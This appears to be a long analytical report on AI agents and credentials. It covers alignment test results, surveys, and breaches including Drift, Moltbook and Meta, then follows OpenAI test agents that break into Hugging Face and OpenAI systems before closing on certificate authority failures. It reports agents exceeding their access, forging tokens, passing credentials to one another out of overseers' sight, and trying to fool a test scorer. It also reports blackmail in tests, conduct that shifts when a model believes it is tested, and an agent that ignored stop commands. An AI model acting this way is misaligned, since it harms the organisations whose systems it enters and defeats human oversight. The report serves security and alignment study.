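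In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored in actual use. In those cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. In Siren, the same model had a misaligned use rate of 12.7%. The ratio between the two figures is meaningless because they cover different behaviour in different units, and monitoring can miss cases. Still, a much higher rate is to be expected in Siren, where the testers put a temptation into every trial. The behaviour also appeared outside Siren, when an external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated this as low severity.

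When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For Siren's 1,700 scenarios, that is roughly one in 570. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios share 26 sandboxes and a limited set of tasks, so they aren't fully independent.

Low rates are less reassuring for misled agents than for misaligned ones. A misaligned agent misuses a credential only if its ordinary work leads it into a tempting situation. An attacker trying to mislead an agent creates the situation, can do so repeatedly, and so partly controls P(s). If planted instructions succeed 1% of the time, an agent that reads a few internal memos may be safe, but one that opens email from anyone would be poorly protected.

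Siren's comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves because every model faced the same scenarios. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is therefore real within those scenarios. But the comparison covers only Claude models, and Anthropic trained them and also designed and ran the test.

### Models that recognise a test

Whether that improvement will carry over to real work depends partly on why the newer models did better. 杨 reports that Anthropic isn't sure. Training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have contributed, and the newer models may also have noticed they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

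Agents can behave very differently when they think they are being tested. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because what the model said may have followed from what it was already inclined to do.

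Anthropic has since looked inside the model for signs that it recognizes tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. The judge scored 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts as showing that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how common this was but hardly anything about its effect, so readers can't tell whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, and it matters for the 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 left the credentials alone because it suspected a trap, it might take them in an office where it suspected nothing.

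A belief that nothing is real can also lead a model to behave worse. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

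This weakens a common excuse for bad laboratory results, that the model had recognised the test as a simulation. A model that reaches this conclusion on poor grounds in a test could do the same in deployment, while holding credentials to a real payroll system. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

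## Agent credentials in use: surveys and breach reports

In Siren, the testers chose which credentials to leave within an agent's reach. At a real company, which credentials an agent can reach depends on how staff issue, share and store them. Most public information about these practices comes from surveys, and security vendors paid for most of those.

### Where the common figures come from

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% rely on shared API keys (secret strings that a program presents instead of a password). They also cite a ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one.

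The 21.9% and 45.6% figures come from a 2026 report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they call. The report is probably based on the survey described in Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. The research company Opinion Matters conducted that survey for Gravitee in December 2025, questioning 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain. They were chief information officers, heads of engineering and similar managers at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees.

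With 750 answers, chance alone could shift the 21.9% by about three points either way. A bigger problem is that these managers can hardly be sure how all their agents log in, because organisations in the same Gravitee report said they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents on average.

Otsuka and colleagues also write as if every organisation without independent agent identities used either shared keys or people's credentials. A company with several agents may well use independent identities, shared keys and people's credentials together.

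The 144 to 1 ratio comes from a count by the security company Entro rather than a survey. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) summarises the count, which covered more than 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025. Most of these may not be AI agents, because the category includes the accounts and keys of any automated software. Cabra names agents as one of several reasons for the category's growth.

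The data also come only from Entro's customers. Cabra argues that excessive privileges are probably more common at other companies, since Entro's customers already take the problem seriously. That is plausible for privileges but not for the ratio, because companies with unusually many machine accounts have the most reason to buy Entro's product.

According to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*, the ratio rose 56% in a year, from 92:1 to 144:1. Cabra says that the number of non-human identities grew by 44%. If both figures described the same companies, their human accounts must have fallen by about 8%. It seems more likely that Entro's mix of customers changed.

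Other estimates differ widely. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts the ratio at 109 to 1, based on a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers. SecurityBuzz's *How a $200 Million Acquisition Exposes the Identity Crisis* cites an estimate of roughly 45 to 1 from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit.

Entro's less well-known findings are more useful for assessing risk. Of its customers' machine identities on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, 5.5% had administrator privileges. Across cloud environments, 7.5% of machine identities were between five and ten years old. Entro also found that 43% of the exposed secrets were outside code repositories, in places such as build logs, project management tools, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Office agents read many of these sources as part of their work, which makes Siren's scenarios look less artificial.

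### Surveys with other sponsors

The technology news outlet VentureBeat ran the closest thing to an independent survey, questioning 107 organisations with more than 100 employees in June 2026. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026), which appears to summarise the results, reports that 69% ran agents that shared credentials and 32% gave each agent its own identity with a limited scope. With a sample this small, the 32% could be off by about nine points even if VentureBeat had picked the organisations at random.

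Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), and the security company Zenity commissioned the Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Although the Alliance is a non-profit, these reports are therefore not independent of vendors. The three largest shares among the login methods Strata reports from its survey add up to 122%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one method.

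| Source | Basis | Who ran or paid for it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Probably 750 technology managers, December 2025 | Gravitee | 21.9% treat agents as independent identities; 45.6% use shared API keys |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Survey of security leaders, published February 2026 | Strata | 44% use static API keys, 43% usernames and passwords, 35% shared service accounts |
| VentureBeat | 107 organisations, June 2026 | VentureBeat | 69% share credentials between agents; 32% give each agent its own |
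| Cabra | 27 million identities, first half of 2025 | Entro | 144 non-human identities per human one |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 2,900 decision-makers, 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | 109 machine identities per human one |

Vendors profit from alarming survey answers and can choose questions that produce them, but managers have little reason to invent bad habits and some reason to hide them. The surveys consistently found that sharing credentials is common and that separate identities for agents are still the exception. VentureBeat, which had no identity product to sell, found the same. The exact percentages are much less reliable. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* also reports, from the Palo Alto Networks survey, that most organisations can explain what their agents are for, but far fewer can define what those agents can access.

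### Tokens from an AI chat product

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing owned by Salesloft, to reach the data of hundreds of companies. Drift held these tokens because customers had connected it to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from about 8 August until at least 18 August. The tokens gave access to customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Larsen and colleagues judge that finding these credentials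 was the main purpose of the theft.

The theft of data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, could have led to another theft. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data the intruder took, according to The Record. It replaced them all and had seen no suspicious use of them.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that the break-in had started months earlier. The intruder was in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from as early as March through June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. When CyberScoop wrote, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

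Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*. Salesforce and Salesloft did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the thefts from its account had ended. The intruder had deleted some traces of the queries, but Larsen and colleagues say that the logs survived, so companies could still reconstruct what had happened.

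Salesloft and Salesforce began cutting off the intruder on 20 August by revoking every active Drift token for Salesforce, including refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Salesloft then believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. But on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email feature, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off Drift's connection to Workspace and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as compromised.

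In early September Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft had replaced the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves through the other service.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Any other product holding the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief, who didn't need to fool or even use Drift's AI. Two months later, intruders stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another business application connected to Salesforce, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Akeyless, a credential-storage vendor, describes a 2026 breach at the software company Vercel that began when an employee adopted an outside AI tool. Password-stealing software later compromised the tool's maker, and attackers used an OAuth token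 with excessive permissions to get into Vercel's internal systems.

### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and send each other messages. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code. In January 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz, browsing the site as ordinary visitors, found within minutes that anyone could read and change its whole database. This kind of database is safe to reach from a browser only if its owner sets rules about which records each visitor may see, and Moltbook had not set them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes the database's contents.

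The Moltbook database held about 1.5 million agents' API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations. With an agent's token, an outsider could post and send messages as that agent. The tokens worked only on Moltbook, but some of the private messages contained keys for other services, including OpenAI, so people could also lose keys they had given their agents for those services.

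Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The platform didn't limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI and not a person with a script. The number of people exposed was therefore far smaller than the number of tokens, and a token was weak evidence of who or what was posting.

Wiz confirmed that it had write access by changing a live post. This access may have been more dangerous than the tokens, because an attacker could have put instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. Some of those agents presumably had access to their owners' email or files.

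Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer about the problem at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found it independently. The first fix protected the table of tokens at 23:29, but visitors could still edit posts until 00:44 the next day, and the last exposed tables stayed open until 01:00. Wiz deleted the data it had taken. Its timeline lists repairs to the database but no replacement of the 1.5 million tokens, and closing the database would not disable any tokens that somebody else had already copied. It is not known whether anybody did copy them.

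### The agent that gave advice at Meta

In March 2026 The Information reported that a "rogue AI agent" had triggered a major security alert at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could reach sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see.

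A person made the change that exposed the data at Meta. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the person who received the response knew it came from a bot. Meta had an obvious interest in making the incident sound like human error, but its statement fits the sequence of events that The Information took from internal documents. The agent did exceed its instructions by posting the response. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach.

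No account describes the agent itself as having access to anything beyond the forum. The rest of the access came from the employee's permissions. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the employee in the role the compiler played in his example.

Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company had no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Meta doesn't seem to have disclosed how many employees could see the data, how many users it concerned, who noticed the exposure or how staff ended it. The Decoder also mentions a case from the month before in which an agent used its access to cause damage directly. Summer Yue, who led safety work in Meta's AI division, had let an agent called OpenClaw act on her behalf, and it deleted her emails against clear instructions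 and ignored her commands to stop.

### How much better authentication would have helped

The Drift thefts are the clearest case for better authentication, and the identity company Okta provides something close to a controlled comparison. Okta was also a Drift customer, and the intruder tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta discovered the attempt only when it checked its logs after hearing about the breach, so the restriction had worked before anyone was looking for an attack. Many online services don't offer such a restriction.

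Okta, which sells products that support proof-of-possession tokens, also argues for them, and its executive Bradbury told CyberScoop that such tokens could have avoided the central problem. The argument is sound, but it depends on where Salesloft would have kept the secret keys. The intruder took the tokens from inside Drift's cloud environment and could have taken the keys too if they had been stored alongside. Salesloft would have had to keep the keys in hardware that doesn't release them, and every service connected to Drift would have had to support the new tokens.

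At Moltbook, proof-of-possession tokens would have made the leaked credentials much less useful. Storing only a hash of each token would have been a simpler way to do this, because a service can use the hash to recognise the token when an agent presents it, but the hash is useless to a thief. Neither measure would have protected the private messages or stopped outsiders from editing posts, because the missing database rules were an authorization failure. An agent that read an altered post would have been misled while still holding a valid credential.

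Better authentication would not have prevented the incident at Meta, because nobody impersonated anyone, the post was labeled as coming from an AI, and the employee who acted on it was authorized to make the change. If the agent had needed approval before posting, the engineer might have caught the error, or might have approved a plausible answer without testing it. Requiring a second person to review any change that widens access to user data would have been a more dependable safeguard, and it would work equally well against bad advice from a colleague.

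### Which breaches become public

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that one agent incident in three is a token theft. An incident reaches the public only if somebody notices it, recognises that an agent was involved and then discloses it. Suppose N incidents happen by a given route, organisations notice and correctly identify a share d of them, and a share p of those become public. The number that outsiders can count is

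N × d × p.

If token thefts and misled agents each caused 100 incidents, organisations noticed half of the thefts and 5% of the misled agents, and 40% of the noticed incidents became public, the public would see 20 thefts and two misled agents. These numbers are invented, but organisations probably do notice thefts more often, because a thief connects from an unfamiliar place and may steal from hundreds of companies at once, while a misled agent makes its requests from the usual machine under its usual name.

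Companies may also attribute an agent's actions to a person. According to a Cloud Security Alliance release, more than two thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Even with good records, people can disagree about which label applies, as the argument over Meta shows.

Disclosure is patchy even when a breach is widely known. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September 2025 that the Drift campaign affected them. That is about 3% of the 700 that Google counted as potentially affected, though some of those may have lost nothing and others may have confirmed later.

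Each of the three incidents also became public in an unusual way. Salesloft had to tell its customers about the Drift breach in order to deal with it. Outsiders could see Moltbook's mistake from a browser, and security companies like to publish such finds. At Meta, somebody let a reporter see internal documents. If Maria's expenses agent sent the managing director's payroll record to the wrong person, her company might fix the problem quietly, and no outsider would have any reason to look.

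Fame distorts the sample in the other direction, because a minor error by an agent makes international news at Meta but not at a regional insurer. Several outlets covered the Meta incident, but much of that coverage repeated The Information's reporting and Meta's reply, so counting articles would greatly overstate the evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, rests on a single article from The Verge that credits The Information.

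Surveys can't make up for the lack of public incident reports. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* summarises results in which 54% of organisations reported an agent security incident or a near miss. That suggests many events never become public, but the figure combines actual harm with near misses. A misaligned agent is probably most likely to become publicly known when it enters another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, because that organisation has its own logs and its own reasons to disclose what happened.

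## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face and into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. No outsider directed them. They got much of their access by using valid credentials, most of which OpenAI had never given them.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The two companies' accounts of events inside Hugging Face draw on different logs and largely agree, but nearly all the information about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI alone.

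### A hacking test with fewer safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests. An internal research prototype carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part with reduced safeguards. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible.

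Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the intrusion for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimated that about 1,200 agents were in contact without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

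The agents had stolen working credentials, and Hugging Face could shut them out by replacing those credentials. OpenAI also had to deal with the agents themselves, which were misaligned.

The case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do anything similar. An agent that handles expenses, for example, would not be asked to hack software, and it would normally run with the safeguards that OpenAI had removed. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the result is consistent with what Siren found about written rules. The 700 agents also weren't independent cases, because they passed credentials and methods to one another. The case is much better evidence about the systems they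 attacked, where the credentials and defenders were real and had not been set up by researchers.

### One credential for many agents

The sandboxes were supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. The agents still needed software components, so OpenAI let them download these from an internal package service and gave many of the agents the same credential for it.

In May, agents began using that credential to leave notes for other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI says they did this without exploiting a vulnerability. The credential let them store files as well as fetch packages, and the service could not distinguish a note from any other file. Because the agents shared the credential, it could not show which of them had made a request. Surveys suggest that many other companies also share credentials between agents.

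On 26 June, agents used the same credential to get an administrator's token through a flaw in the package service. The service signed this token itself, so later checks would find a valid signature on a permission that no person had granted. Within 22 minutes of getting the token, agents had created two accounts with administrator rights. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes "reader is ADMIN?" from the reasoning of an agent that found such a flaw.

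The agents kept this access until 5 July, when OpenAI investigated an outage that their heavy use had caused. It found an unauthorised account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service no longer gave new test runs the shared credential, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the public internet early on 8 July. They no longer had the shared credential, but the rebuilt service still answered some requests from callers who had not logged in. On 9 July it issued such callers access tokens valid for a year. Agents tried again to get administrator rights but failed until they found another flaw four days later.

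### Tokens that strangers had left in public

People often publish credentials by accident, for example in a file they upload or text they paste into a public site. In May, agents found several Hugging Face user tokens exposed this way and used them to search for a missing file and to create repositories. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion.

On 9 July agents found a leaked credential for a customer's account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. For the next four days agents kept stolen data and more credentials in that account. OpenAI found no sign that they got any further into the company's systems.

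The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could upload material, then passed the tokens to other agents. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and its users had exposed them, and nothing about a request showed that the caller was not the token's owner.

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account, so these tokens may have given the agents little more than they could have got by registering. But whatever the agents uploaded with them appeared under other people's names. Proof-of-possession tokens would have helped, unless the users had also published the secret keys.

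### From a worker's token to a signing key

Hugging Face's "workers" are machines that open the datasets users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent used a dataset to exploit a flaw in the workers' software and make a worker return its secrets, including credentials for production systems and cloud storage. Agents first ran their own commands on a worker at 16:07 UTC that day.

They then found that the worker's credentials gave access to much more than dataset processing. Each worker had a token for its service account, an identity that programs use. With that token, agents could read a second credential, which belonged to the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines run as one). According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, Hugging Face had shared this second credential across clusters and given it full administrator rights. The agents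 became administrators of two clusters within one second.

OpenAI says its agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Counting from the first leak of production secrets that morning adds about eleven and a half hours. 11 July was a Saturday, so a security team with a lightly staffed weekend shift could have missed the entire escalation by either count.

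Administrator access exposed more credentials. One store of production secrets held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, databases, staff messaging and virtual private network (VPN), which lets approved machines join the company's internal network from outside. They used the VPN key to enrol an outside machine they controlled, which got them past the network restrictions around the source code. A restriction like the one that protected Okta from the Drift thief fails if the thief can also steal the credential used to approve machines.

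The agents also obtained signing material, which let them forge tokens instead of stealing them. On 12 July, Hugging Face's internal storage service accepted a forged token, and the same day agents used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Intruders have previously stolen signing keys from other issuers and used them to forge tokens.

The direct damage was limited. Agents copied four private code repositories and changed one, but Hugging Face never merged or released the change. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to extracts from its later timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. The agents were probably looking for those solutions specifically, since their credentials would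 have let them access much more.

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the security organisation SANS's Internet Storm Center, says exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. This seems right for the spread through Hugging Face, but not for the entry, which needed flaws in the dataset software. With narrower credentials, the agents would still have got into a worker, but they would have had much more trouble getting out of it. Hugging Face listed overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses, and thought a capable human attacker could also have exploited them.

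The difference was the number of attempts. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions made between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (17,613 in its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*), an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The count starts two days before the agents reached any of Hugging Face's machines because it includes their preparations on an outside service.

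### The signing key left in the package service

On 13 July, during the attack on Hugging Face, agents exploited a new flaw in OpenAI's package service and copied the key it used to sign tokens. They used the key to forge an administrator's token, which the service accepted.

OpenAI's revocations of 5 July did not protect against this, because they covered only credentials that already existed. For the next six days, OpenAI did not know that anyone had taken the key.

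On 19 July, agents in a separate test run came across the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens, which the earlier agents had left in a part of the package service that callers could read without logging in. The new agents used them to make another administrator's token, which the service also accepted. They ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's Astra, so the access had passed from one model to another without any person handing it over. Unlike the temptations that Siren's testers set up on purpose, these were left by other agents.

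OpenAI points out that agents that could create new administrator credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running in the service. A search for malware could therefore have found nothing while the agents still had access.

The agents used the package service to get into other OpenAI systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The same day, they used stolen tokens to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

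### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals produced by a language model that sorts through its security records. According to its timeline, the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

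OpenAI noticed later, and its first alert was about different activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by accounts connected with the package service. The pattern of use triggered the alert, since the forged credentials had passed the service's checks. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

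OpenAI still didn't know about its part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face again. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

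There had been earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, less than a day after agents first became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept administrator access for another eight days. OpenAI says that even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the contact between agents was.

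Part of the difficulty may have been that the test itself involved hacking, so an alert about hacking could have an innocent explanation. An alert that a company's expenses agent was scanning the network would have no such explanation. Forlini (2026), however, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

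OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI built up the system after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The people on call would also have had to stop the run in response to the page, and they did not stop it after the alert of 27 June.

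### Withdrawing the credentials

By 16 July Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, and it had begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. To find which credentials were affected, it had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the attack data, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in those records from going to an outside company. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

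The published dates for the main credentials are patchy.

| Credential | Issuer | What it opened | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential for the package service | OpenAI | Packages and file storage; administrator rights through a flaw | 5 July; removed from new test runs by 6 July |
| 14 exposed user tokens | Hugging Face | Uploads in the users' names | No date published |
| Exposed storage-account credential | Organization 1 | A place to keep stolen data and credentials | No date published |
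| Production credentials | Hugging Face and its suppliers | Clusters, cloud accounts, the internal network and source code | By 16 July, for those Hugging Face had identified |
| Signing material for Hugging Face's storage service | Hugging Face | Forged tokens that the service accepted | No separate date published |
| Signing key for the package service | OpenAI | New administrator tokens at will | No date published; OpenAI blocked research access to the service on 20 July |

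Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, including one from the afternoon of 19 July that lasted about eight hours. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, started rebuilding the whole cluster, and eventually removed the package service from the research environment. Removing the service dealt with the stolen signing key more thoroughly than replacing the key would have, because no service was left to accept tokens signed with it. OpenAI could do this because the service was internal, whereas Hugging Face could hardly have switched off its own storage.

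OpenAI also had to withdraw the models, because a persistent agent with a clean set of credentials might have started looking for more. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed because it had so little traffic.

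## Certificate authority failures and stolen signing keys

The signing keys that OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026 each worked on one company's systems, while a certificate authority (CA) key works on almost everyone's. That made CAs attractive targets long before AI agents existed. CA failures and thefts of other issuers' signing keys show what happens when someone can forge credentials instead of stealing them.

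### Any CA can vouch for almost any site

Every browser relies on a root store, a list of the certificate authorities (CAs) whose signatures it accepts. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that a CA on the list, or one that a listed CA has vouched for, signed a certificate for the bank's address. It doesn't normally check whether the bank chose that CA. A CA that has never dealt with the bank can therefore issue a certificate for the bank's address, and the browser will accept it.

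This makes the system about as secure as its weakest CA. If each of 100 CAs has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A bank can't lower this risk by choosing its own CA carefully.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists what an attacker needs to exploit a false certificate: the certificate's private key, victims whose software trusts the CA, and a way to intercept traffic between the victims and the real site. Few criminals could intercept a whole country's traffic, but it is much easier for someone who controls the country's networks.

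### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the 2011 breach and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. The intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the protected segment with the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. It identified 531 false certificates and said the list was incomplete.

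DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. But some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. The intruder could therefore have the device sign false certificates without taking a key out of it. An AI company that keeps the key that signs its agents' credentials in similar hardware would face the same problem if an intruder took over the server that sends the hardware signing requests.

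DigiNotar noticed the breach itself, through a daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security company and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

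DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had rejected the certificate because it ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A browser without that check would have accepted it because it came from a trusted CA. By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept Iranian users' traffic to Google, which probably exposed their passwords and email.

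Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid. These checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers didn't make such checks.

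Nobody could tell how many other false certificates existed, because the CA servers kept their own logs and the intruder had tampered with them. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's records. The software might also have been able to produce copies of genuine certificates that differed only in their keys. On 1 September, DigiNotar therefore changed its server to approve only certificates it knew to be genuine, instead of rejecting only those it knew to be false.

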